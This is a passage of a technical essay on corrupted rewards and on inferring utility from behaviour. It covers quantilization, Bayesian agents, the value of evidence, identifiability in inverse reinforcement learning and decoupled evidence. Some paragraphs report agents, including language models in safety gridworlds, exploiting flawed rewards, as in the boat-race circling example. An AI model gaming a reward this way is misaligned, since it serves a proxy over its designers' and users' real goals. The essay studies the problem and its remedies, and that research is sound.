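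- the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps
- it can stay in any state for as long as it likes
- high true rewards are common, in the sense that for every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ.

The last property means, for example, that at least half of the risky states are worth 0.5 or more. It rules out the earlier case of one valuable state among many worthless ones.

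One Bayesian agent maximizes expected observed reward, as AIXI does, while another maximizes expected true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. Both start with a prior that gives every environment in the class a positive probability. Even so, in some classes that satisfy all the assumptions, both agents' worst-case regret per step tends to 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states.

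The construction needs only two corrupt states. Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of ten risky states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It visits them all, then settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. In one possible world, that state's true reward is 0.1, the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1, and the other eight observed rewards are correct. The true rewards are still 0.1 to 1, so high rewards are as common as the assumption requires. The agent gets 0.9 less than it could have on every step forever, and almost any other choice would have been better.

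An agent that pursues true reward may not settle on the state with the highest observed reward, because its prior might make it distrust a perfect score. But whichever state it settles on, there is a world in the class where that state has a true reward of 0.1 and another state has a true reward of 1, with at most two corruptions. The argument requires only that the agent settles on a single state in at least one world. Nearly all priors satisfy this condition, though some that are spread very evenly may not.

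This agent fails because it can observe a state's reward only while in that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a false report. It fails even though it reasons correctly from its evidence and does not seek high reported rewards.

### Choosing at random among good-looking states

Both Bayesian agents can lose almost everything because they commit to one state, which may be corrupt. An agent that spreads its choice over many promising states is less vulnerable to corrupt ones. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a method, called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the method, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

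In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent first explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one state uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there.

Suppose that there are N states, all of them risky, in an easy environment. At least (1 − δ)N of them have a true reward of δ or more. The corruption does most harm if it makes q worthless states look good as well. The chance of picking one of those is then at most q/((1 − δ)N), and any other choice brings at least δ per step. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

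δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).

A higher threshold raises the first factor but lowers the second, since it leaves fewer good states to hide among. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound is about 0.06, whereas the Bayesian agents can have a regret close to 1. If one in a hundred is corrupt, the bound is 0.19. In the ten-state example, with two corrupt states, the bound is a weak 0.69, but the agent does better than that in the world described above. Its threshold is about 0.55, so it chooses among the states with observed rewards from 0.6 to 1. Their true rewards average 0.62, so its regret is 0.38 instead of 0.9. When all the observed rewards are true, this protection lowers the agent's average reward to 0.8, compared with 1 for the maximizer.

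The agent must randomize over states that earn reward independently. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment with one honest state worth slightly less than 1 and one corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0. One action leads to the honest state and all the others lead to the corrupt one. An agent that picks actions partly at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, but a quantilizer chooses between the two states with equal probability. They also define a quantilizer for environments where the agent has to keep moving to earn reward. It chooses among policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states, but its guarantee is often much weaker. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so they expect a quantilizer could accept the lower score and choose from many winning policies.

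They tested the simple version on a small grid of tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each truly worth 0.9, and empty tiles worth 0.1. They compared quantilizers with Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and with a "softmax" variant that picks actions with higher estimates more often. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps per run. The last row of the table, which is not from the experiment, gives the average for an agent that chooses evenly among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles.

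| Agent | True reward per step, 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, where it observed a reward of about 0.92 per step. The quantilizers observed about as much reward in most cases and earned far more true reward. Their true reward varied widely between runs because a run that settled on the corrupt tile earned almost none.

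Their results are close to the calculated ones with two or four goal tiles, but not with one. In that case all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, so each quantilizer should have earned about 0.45, yet the one with δ = 0.8 earned hardly more than softmax. The gap is too large to be chance over 100 runs, so the program probably did not choose evenly between the two tiles. The theorem does not cover this grid in any case, because most of its tiles are worth only 0.1, so high rewards are rare.

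Quantilization also assumes a limit on the number of corrupt states, which the agent cannot verify. If the channel reverses every reward, the states that look best are the worst, and choosing at random among them does not protect the agent.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that language models placed in gridworlds designed for safety research also exploit flawed rewards. The paper attributes this to a capable model optimizing a proxy, and suggests that better exploration may not be enough to fix it.

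### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

These theorems assume the least favourable world in a class, and a critic may object that nobody has to plan for a sensor that reverses everything. Philosophers have raised a similar objection to David Wolpert's original no-free-lunch theorems, in which he argued that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that this average gives equal weight to every way of labelling the unseen examples. Under that weighting, past examples carry no information about new ones, so the theorems assume that learning is impossible. Their criticism does not refute the weaker claim that, for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

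The theorem about corrupted rewards is of this weaker kind. It assumes no distribution over environments, so the objection to Wolpert's weighting does not apply to it. But it shows only that for each policy there is a world where that policy does badly, and does not establish how seriously to take that world.

One answer is to weight worlds by simplicity. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, study this approach in a related problem, finding the maximum of an unknown function. Under the universal distribution, some search methods beat others. But the advantage is limited, because the worst function for any computable method can be described briefly as the output of a program that tries the method on every function and picks the one on which it does worst. The average number of evaluations a method needs therefore still grows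 in proportion to the number of points to search. They caution against reading this too pessimistically, since the constant of proportionality may be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a method that takes 100 bits to describe.

That reassurance does not apply when rewards are corrupted, because the bad world for a given policy is an ordinary world with its rewards reversed, and the reversal may add only a few bits to the description.

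A second reply is that a maximizer tends to end up in corrupt states because it searches for the highest observed reward, and a fault that inflates rewards makes corrupt states look best. If corruption were distributed at random, a maximizer would seldom encounter it. Everitt and colleagues note that in their examples the corrupt states coincide with the states the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if the two were unrelated. They compare quantilization to shuffling a list before sorting it with an algorithm that is slow on certain inputs.

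The critic is right that designers often know more than the theorem assumes. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) study a milder fault, in which an arbitrary number replaces the reward with some small probability at each step. Both describe learners that can tolerate this fault because most of the rewards from every state are still correct. If one reward in twenty is arbitrary, the median of many rewards from the same state hardly moves. The median doesn't help in the shower, where every reward is false and the median is 1.

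Another restriction is that rewards may be missing but never false. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study agents whose monitor, such as a human supervisor, either reveals the true reward or hides it. In their example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold. Going left leads to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. Their algorithm explores until it is confident it will not see a reward there, then assumes the worst and takes the gold. They prove that it converges to the policy that is best in the worst of the worlds it cannot tell apart, even if that means passing up the treasure.

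Assuming the worst is useful here because the agent knows the value of the gold. If any reward may be corrupt, each state is worth 0 in some world and every policy has a worst-case total of 0, so the agent cannot use this rule to choose between policies.

### Acting on odds that never change

A Bayesian agent can choose where a pessimist cannot, because it weighs each world by its probability. For a world and its reversal, the result takes one line of algebra. If the agent gives the first world probability p, the expected total of policy π is

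p × G(π) + (1 − p) × (t − G(π)) = (1 − p) × t + (2p − 1) × G(π).

If p is more than one half, the policy with the highest expected total is the one with the highest G(π), so the agent acts as it would if it were certain of the more probable world. At p = ½ the second term is zero, so every policy has the same expected total and the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another.

Suppose the robot assigns odds of 8 to 1 that the shower is worth 0 and baking 0.8, rather than the reverse, so it bakes. Under these odds, its regret per step is 0 with probability 8/9 and 0.8 with probability 1/9. Its expected regret is therefore about 0.089 per step, compared with 0.4 if it chose by coin toss. The robot thus acts well if its prior is well founded. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns only the worse of the two worlds. But the robot's total expected regret keeps growing, as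 do the prediction losses of an agent that never observes utility, and reaches about 89,000 after a million steps.

The robot does better still if it has an option whose value it knows. Suppose it knows that baking is worth 0.8, and only the shower's reward may be corrupt, so the shower is worth either 1 or 0. It should bake unless it is more than 80 per cent sure that the shower is worth 1. If it considers the two values equally likely, it bakes for ever, never learns which is correct, and never loses more than 0.2 per step. A similar argument covers any set of equivalent hypotheses if one policy is close to the best under all of them. The agent can follow that policy without determining which hypothesis is true.

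### Evidence that cannot change the choice

An uncertain agent would normally have a reason to look for more evidence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it rationally. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) contains a short proof of the same property for agents that choose actions based on their history, and treats the property as a simple case of a theorem by David Blackwell.

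Good's argument compares two ways of choosing. Let P(h) be the probability of hypothesis h, P(k | h) the probability of test result k under h, and U(a, h) the utility of action a if h is true. An agent that sees the result before it acts can expect

Σ over k of [max over a of Σ over h of P(h) · P(k | h) · U(a, h)].

An agent that acts without the test must choose the same action for every k, so its expected value cannot be higher than that of an agent that runs the test first. The two values are equal if a single action is best after every possible result.

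Equivalent hypotheses always meet this condition. They give each result k the same probability, P(k), so P(k) factors out of the maximum. Because these probabilities add up to 1, the expected value of acting after the test equals the value of acting without it, and the evidence is worth nothing.

The robot with a reliable kitchen shows the difference between weak evidence and evidence of this kind. It starts out considering the shower equally likely to be faithful or corrupt, and a test reports one or the other.

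| Accuracy of the test | Probability that the shower is worth 1 after "faithful" | What the robot does | Expected reward per step | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | bakes after either report | 0.80 | 0 |
| 70 per cent | 0.7 | bakes after either report | 0.80 | 0 |
| 90 per cent | 0.9 | showers after "faithful", otherwise bakes | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 100 per cent | 1 | showers after "faithful", otherwise bakes | 0.90 | 0.10 |

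A single test with 70 per cent accuracy is worthless because it cannot raise the robot's confidence above 80 per cent. But if two independent tests of this kind both give the result "faithful", the probability rises to about 0.84 and the robot goes to the shower, so the pair is worth 0.013 per step. Tests with 50 per cent accuracy are worth nothing, no matter how many the robot runs.

A Bayesian agent in this position should therefore not give anything up for more data, however uncertain it is. Other exploration methods can lead an agent to do so. A common one adds a bonus to actions whose rewards the agent has seldom observed. Kazemipour and colleagues note that if a reward is never observable, the bonus never shrinks, and the agent will keep trying to observe it forever. Their algorithm assumes the worst about unobserved rewards partly to prevent this.

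The value of evidence also depends on the likelihood function the designer supplies. Suppose a person in the kitchen warns the robot about the shower. If the designer has specified that such warnings are uninformative, the robot has no reason to spend even one step listening. The chance to hear a warning is worth 0.1 per step to a robot whose designer has specified that they are always right.

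## How far observed behaviour narrows the possibilities

A person's choices are also evidence about her utility. Someone who often walks a long way for coffee probably values it, and an observer can learn this without receiving any reward signal. One reply to the impossibility proof is therefore that an agent should learn utility by watching people. Behaviour rules out many utility functions, but how many depends on what the observer assumes about people's beliefs and how they make choices.

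### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function behind someone's policy, reversing the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding a policy that earns a high total reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment. As in Mindermann and Armstrong's work, the reward function is what the person really wants, and the observer never sees it. The usual methods assume a particular planner, or rule for turning goals into behaviour, whereas Mindermann and Armstrong left the planner open.

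The approach works on a large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' preferences, fitted to 110 million trips on Google Maps. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. However, a model can recommend good routes even if its reward function differs from the travellers' true one.

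Ng and Russell characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If reward depends only on the current state, a policy is optimal exactly when its action in each state leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh, derive this step by step.

Suppose a person steps right in every cell of the three-cell corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the cells have rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃ from left to right, her policy is optimal exactly when

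R₃ ≥ R₂ and R₁ ≤ 0.1 × R₂ + 0.9 × R₃.

Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 satisfy both conditions, but so do 0.8, 0 and 1, which make the left-hand cell nearly as good as the right-hand one. If the right-hand cell flooded, an assistant would need to know which set is correct. Rewards of 0 everywhere also fit, because they make every policy optimal.

### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward function leave the best policies unchanged in every environment. Andrew Ng and colleagues described the most important family of these, potential shaping, in 1999. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it by the formula

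R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here R(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state. The person gains γΦ(s′) when she enters state s′ and loses Φ(s′) when she leaves it.

The effect on the total is easy to calculate. Over a course of events s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are

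[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the person starts, not on what she does. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Suppose the true reward in the corridor is 1 for a step that ends in the right-hand cell and 0 for any other step. Let the potential be 10 in the left-hand cell and 0 elsewhere.

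| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| from the middle to the left | 0 | 9 |
| against the left-hand wall | 0 | −1 |
| from the left to the middle | 0 | −10 |
| from the middle to the right | 1 | 1 |
| against the right-hand wall | 1 | 1 |
| from the right to the middle | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward for stepping into the left-hand cell is nine times that for stepping into the right-hand one. But leaving the left-hand cell one step later subtracts 0.9 × 10 = 9, and staying there for ever subtracts the same total. A person who maximizes either the original or the shaped reward goes right.

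### What a noisy expert reveals

People sometimes take worse actions, and these mistakes are informative. If a person often makes one mistake and almost never makes another, the second is probably worse for her. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out exactly how much an observer can learn from such a person.

Let f(s, a) be her reward for taking action a in state s, and let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that state s′ follows. Her value for an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value v of the state that follows:

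Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), summed over next states s′.

The agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where λ measures how noisy her choices are. If λ is 1 and one of two actions is worth 2 more than the other, she takes the better action about 88 per cent of the time. In the model of Cao and colleagues, she also values variety in her choices, which makes this noisy policy the best for her.

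With v(s) defined to include the value of variety, her policy is π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′).

The observer can estimate π by watching for long enough, but cannot observe v. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of v, the reward function from this formula produces exactly the observed policy. In the corridor, the observer must find six rewards, one for each action in each cell. The policy supplies three numbers, the probability of stepping right in each cell, so the three values of v remain free.

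Two reward functions that fit the same policy π differ by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. Setting the potential v to zero everywhere gives f = λ ln π, a reward for doing what the person usually does. This is close to the greedy pair of Mindermann and Armstrong. Fixing the planner does exclude the reversed reward function, because the same planner with the opposite reward would produce different behaviour.

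*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general sets of states and actions. Only shaping and changes to the reward in situations the expert never reaches still leave behaviour the same. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses one of the compatible reward functions and gives guarantees for estimating it from limited data. More data brings the estimate closer to that function, which may not be the true one.

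### Two people, or one person in two worlds

The observer can resolve the ambiguity by also watching someone with the same reward function and a different discount factor. Suppose λ is 1 and one person has a discount factor of 0. In the middle cell of the corridor, her log-odds of stepping right rather than left are 1, so the immediate reward for stepping right is larger by 1. Another person has a discount factor of 0.9, and her log-odds are 4. The extra 3 must come from discounted future value, so the right-hand cell is worth 3/0.9, or about 3.33, more to her than the left-hand one.

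The same comparison in the other cells gives the remaining differences in v. The formula then gives every reward up to a shared additive constant, which does not affect behaviour.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works whenever the two decision problems are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) · w̃(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is constant, where γ̃ and T̃ belong to the other problem. A sufficient difference in dynamics can therefore replace the difference in discount factors. With n states and k actions, there are n × k equations for 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds if actions have varied enough effects. If the problems are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement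 Learning* (2026) offers algorithms for choosing the dynamics in which to watch an expert, so that a few demonstrations suffice.

One person may be enough if her reward depends only on the state. In each cell of the corridor, her odds then give the difference in v between the two cells she could step into. These three differences determine v up to a constant, and the formula gives the reward. They also test the assumption, which is false if the difference between the left-hand and right-hand cells does not equal the sum of the other two. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which this method works, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates as a condition on the dynamics. The condition fails, for example, if home always leads to the office and the office always leads home, because she then never chooses between the two.

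Changes in behaviour as a deadline approaches can also reveal the reward function up to a constant, if that function stays the same over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth. The environment must offer enough different routes for this to work.

All these results assume that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factors and λ, and that the people being compared want the same things.

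### Which ambiguities are harmless

An observer does not always need to know the exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues treat both a source of data and an intended use as functions of the reward. If any two reward functions that produce the same data also produce the same result in use, the data are enough to identify that result, and the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless. The table gives their main classes, assuming unlimited data and use in the same environment the data came from.

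| Data | What remains undetermined | What the data is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| all the best actions in every state | any change that keeps the same actions best | finding a best policy, but usually not ranking the others |
| noisy choices in every state | shaping, and redistribution between outcomes | ranking all policies |
| noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | rewards for impossible steps | ranking all policies |
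| error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour | at least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes everything but their order | not always enough to find a best policy |
| choices between lotteries over whole courses of events | scale, some shaping, and rewards for unreachable steps | ranking all policies |

Noisy comparisons can be more informative than error-free ones. If a person follows a logistic choice rule with λ = 1 and chooses one outcome over another 73 per cent of the time, the outcomes' utilities differ by about 1. A person who never errs reveals only which outcome is better. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 to one person, and 0, 2 and 3 to another. Both people rank the outcomes identically, so error-free comparisons of the outcomes can't distinguish them. Yet the first person prefers an even chance of the best or worst outcome, worth 1.5, to the middle outcome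 for certain, and the second does not.

The redistribution in the table concerns rewards that depend on an action's outcome. Suppose a woman goes fishing and catches something on half of her trips. A trip may be worth 2 to her with a catch and 0 without one. Or she may go for the quiet and dislike gutting fish, so that a trip is worth 0 with a catch and 2 without. Both reward functions average 1 per trip, so they predict the same choices. If someone restocks the lake so that she always catches something, a trip is worth 2 under the first function and 0 under the second.

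Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, for all the standard models of behaviour, data from one environment cannot guarantee a reward function whose optimal policies remain correct when the dynamics change, even slightly. Extreme rewards explain why. Suppose a fisher has a 50 per cent chance of a catch, and staying at home is worth 0. If a catch is worth 1,000 and no catch is worth −998, a trip is worth 1 on average. Exchanging the two rewards gives the same average, so her decision to fish is consistent with both. If the chance of a catch rises to 51 per cent, a trip is worth about 21 with the original rewards, but about −19 with the rewards exchanged, in which case she should stay at home.

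This is a worst case, and the effect is smaller if the observer can rule out such extreme rewards. If every reward lies between −10 and 10, the same change in the lake alters the value of a trip by at most 0.18. Skalse and colleagues add that their strong result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each action in each state has the same reward in both environments. For the fishing trip, that would mean treating a catch as a separate state with its own reward.

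Shaping also stops being harmless when the discount factor changes. If the discount factor in the corridor falls to 0.5, going right from the middle is worth 2 under both reward functions in the earlier table. But under the shaped reward, stepping left and staying there is now worth 9 − 1 = 8, so an agent that had learned this function would wrongly go left.

A learned reward function sometimes transfers to changed conditions. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. After the experimenters disabled two of its legs, a policy learned by imitation failed completely, but a reward function learned with a different method let the robot develop a new, crawling gait. That method guarantees transfer only when the dynamics are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust also cite work showing that some predictions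 about changed environments are the same for every reward function compatible with the observed behaviour.

### The walk to the closed café

The formula of Cao and colleagues includes the dynamics, T, which they assume both the person and the observer know. But the person plans with the dynamics she believes in, so the formula should use those. If the observer attributes different beliefs to her, the same behaviour yields a different reward function.

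Suppose a woman can stay at home, which is worth 0, or walk to a café that happens to be closed. Her choices are noisy with λ equal to 1, and she goes with a probability of 0.88, which means that going is worth 2 more to her than staying. Suppose also that coffee is worth 3 to her and that she thinks the café is open with probability p. If the walk itself is worth r, then r + 3p = 2, so

r = 2 − 3p.

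If she is 90 per cent sure that the café is open, the walk is a chore worth −0.7 that she puts up with for the coffee. If she knows that it is closed, the walk is a pleasure worth 2. Coffee then plays no part in her decision, so its value could be any number.

An assistant has to choose between these explanations. If a woman wants coffee and dislikes the walk, the assistant could warn her that the café is closed and bring her a cup at home. If she wants the walk, she loses 2 units of utility when the assistant persuades her to stay, and the coffee may be worth nothing to her.

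A Bayesian observer can assign probabilities to both wants and beliefs. Suppose the observer thinks a person is equally likely to value coffee at 3 and the walk at −0.7, or coffee at 0 and the walk at 2. Independently of this, the person either knows that the café is closed or is 90 per cent sure that it is open. The probability of going is 0.33 for someone who wants coffee and knows the café is closed, and 0.88 in the other three cases. Suppose the observer watches ten people, known to share the same wants and beliefs, and all ten go. Each decides only once, so nobody chooses again after finding the café closed.

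| Prior probability that they think the café is open | Probability that they want coffee, after one person goes | After all ten go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.00006 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The data rules out only people who want coffee and know there is none. It never changes the relative odds of misinformed coffee drinkers and people who like the walk, so the observer's conclusion about desire depends on its prior about knowledge.

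It would help to see what the walkers do at the door, since someone who wants coffee will probably try the handle. But this helps because the observer considers a love of locked doors unlikely. If any reward function is possible, then for every belief the observer might attribute to the person, the formula gives a reward function that fits the whole policy, including trying the handle.

### What economists assume about beliefs

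Economists reached similar conclusions earlier. In models of dynamic discrete choice, they infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when to retire or whether to have another child. They attribute apparent randomness in these choices to influences that the person sees but the economist does not. Under a common assumption about how these influences vary, the choice probabilities have the same form as the noisy expert's.

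Rust showed in 1994 that the data does not determine such models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, show that an economist must also supply the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen influences, and the present and future utility of one reference option. Exactly one utility function for the other options then fits the data. Different assumptions give a different utility function that fits equally well. Magnac and Thesmar also cite Charles Manski's result that the data cannot determine the discount factor, because a model of people who ignore the future always fits equally well. In the formula above, this is the case where v is zero.

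Even so, they find that the data determines one quantity once the discount factor and the distribution are given. This quantity is the difference in value between two plans. One is to choose some option now and the reference option next, and the other is to choose the reference option both times. Both plans continue with the best choices afterwards.

These results already take people's beliefs as known. Magnac and Thesmar assume "perfect expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities, which they call quite a strong assumption. Without it, observed behaviour leaves much more undetermined. In the corridor, the policy gives three numbers, while the unknowns are six rewards, one discount factor and twelve numbers for the person's beliefs about where each step might lead.

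Fixing the reward of a reference option can also be a substantial assumption. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong value may still fit behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. The assumption is easier to defend in some settings. In a study of online serialized fiction, Lee and colleagues set the reward for leaving the story to zero, since a reader who leaves pays nothing and reads nothing more.

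### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

Statistical methods can estimate rewards and dynamics jointly. The approach that Rawat and Rust set out maximizes the probability of the whole record:

product over all steps of π(a | s; r, p) × p(s′ | s, a).

The factor π is the probability of the person's choice, given the reward function r and the dynamics p. The other factor is the probability of what happened next. The outcomes show what p is, and the choices then provide evidence about r. Economists make this manageable by assuming that r and p have a known mathematical form with few parameters.

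The method depends on using the same p in both factors, which assumes that people believe the true dynamics, an assumption economists call rational expectations. At the café, the door is always locked in the record, so an observer using the method would set p to zero and conclude that people go for the sake of the walk. This is the first row of the table, where the observer becomes almost certain after ten people. The conclusion is wrong if those people were misinformed. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that work directly from observed sequences of states, without estimating the dynamics, implicitly make the same assumption.

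If the factors include separate dynamics for the world and for the person's beliefs, the outcomes no longer provide evidence about the beliefs. Knowing the reward is one alternative source of evidence. Anderson and colleagues studied how professional tennis players choose the direction of their serves, assuming that a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how players thought each serve would affect their chances of winning, and they attribute poor choices to mistaken beliefs. Similarly, in the café example, an observer who knows that coffee is worth 3 and the walk −0.7 can infer from the woman's choices that p is 0.9.

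Cognitive scientists have modelled how people infer others' desires and beliefs together, treating them as planners whose beliefs may be false. Knowing what someone has seen can help with this inference. If the woman has just walked past a sign with the opening hours, she probably does not expect coffee. This again assumes that people notice signs and believe them.

Field experiments cited by Rawat and Rust provide evidence that such assumptions can be good enough. Researchers fitted a model to the control group only, then accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. This supports the assumptions for changes of the kind tested, but it does not distinguish between reward functions that predict the same response.

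### When the model of the person is wrong

Every method so far assumes some rule for how people choose, and the real rule is more complicated. Skalse and Abate show that which errors in the assumed rule are harmless depends on what the observer wants to know.

An observer that assumes a particular pattern of noisy choice can find a best policy even if it is quite wrong about the pattern, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the amount of noise, because that error just rescales the inferred rewards. An observer that assumes perfect choices has no such margin for error.

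Errors about dynamics or discounting remove the guarantees. Skalse and Abate prove that under the standard models, even a slight error about the dynamics can lead to a very different inferred reward function. As with the fishing trip, the proof allows extreme rewards. In the café example, an error of 0.01 in p changes the inferred value of the walk by 0.03 if coffee is worth 3, and by 30 if coffee is worth 3,000.

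Small errors about behaviour can matter too. If a person chooses one of two actions 50.1 per cent of the time, a change of 0.2 percentage points reverses her inferred preference. Skalse and Abate observe that their proof of this problem applies only to people who are nearly indifferent between everything, and they suggest excluding reward functions that describe such people.

Errors about discounting are likely in practice. Most methods assume that each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same factor, but psychologists find that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. People also avoid or seek risk in ways that the usual models leave out. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human choice caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors. Shah and colleagues tried to learn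 the model of choice from data instead of specifying it, and had considerable practical difficulty.

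## Which further evidence makes utility learnable

An observer who infers utility from behaviour must assume how people choose, and the behaviour does not confirm that assumption. Other kinds of evidence allow more checking. For example, if an agent can hear about the same state in several places, a false report in one place may conflict with true reports elsewhere. An agent that knows roughly how common false reports are can use these conflicts to learn utilities it never observes.

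### Hearing about one state from another

In the corrupted-reward model, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues remove this restriction by adding decoupled evidence, which the agent can receive in one state about the value of another. For example, a person in the kitchen can tell the house robot what showering is worth.

Formally, an agent in state s receives a randomly drawn state s′ and a report R̂_s(s′) of the reward that s′ appears to have from s. The report is blank if the agent cannot learn about s′ from s. A state is corrupt if at least one report the agent receives there is false. This definition suits faulty sensors. For example, water in a robot's circuits may garble every report it receives in the shower, whichever state the report is about, but not the reports it receives in the kitchen.

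Their smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent sees a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. It can rule out only true rewards of 1 and 0, which would require both states to be corrupt. An agent with decoupled evidence is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If either value were wrong, both states would be corrupt, so the agent knows both true rewards.

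The general theorem says that some policy learns the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps if three conditions hold:

- the agent can get from any state to any other
- the designers have made some states safe, so that all reports there are true, and at most q of the other states are corrupt (the set of safe states may be empty)
- the agent can hear about each state from at least one safe state, or from more than 2q states.

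The agent can believe a report from a safe state. If more than 2q states report on the same state, at most q of the reports are false, so at least q + 1 are true. The true reports all agree and outnumber the false ones, so they form a majority. The rest of the proof shows that an agent that acts at random will eventually hear every report. If there are n states and k actions, and the best route between any two states takes at most D steps on average, the expected time to hear every report is at most 4 × D × k^(2D) × n³ steps. For the three-cell corridor, this bound is 3,456 steps.

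The table shows how many corrupt states a majority vote tolerates when no state is known to be safe.

| States from which the agent hears about the target | Corrupt states tolerated | True reports, at worst | False reports, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 21 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

With four reporting states and two corrupt ones, the vote can end in a tie. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent can sometimes manage with fewer reports by identifying corrupt states and ignoring them. Suppose at most one room in the house is corrupt, and the robot hears in the kitchen and the hall that the shower is worth 0, but in the study that it is worth 1. The study must be corrupt, so no other room is, and a single report from the kitchen is enough to determine the garden's value.

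Under the theorem's conditions, the regret per step of a Bayesian agent that pursues true reward tends to zero. Without decoupled evidence, two corrupt states could make the same agent lose almost all the available true reward.

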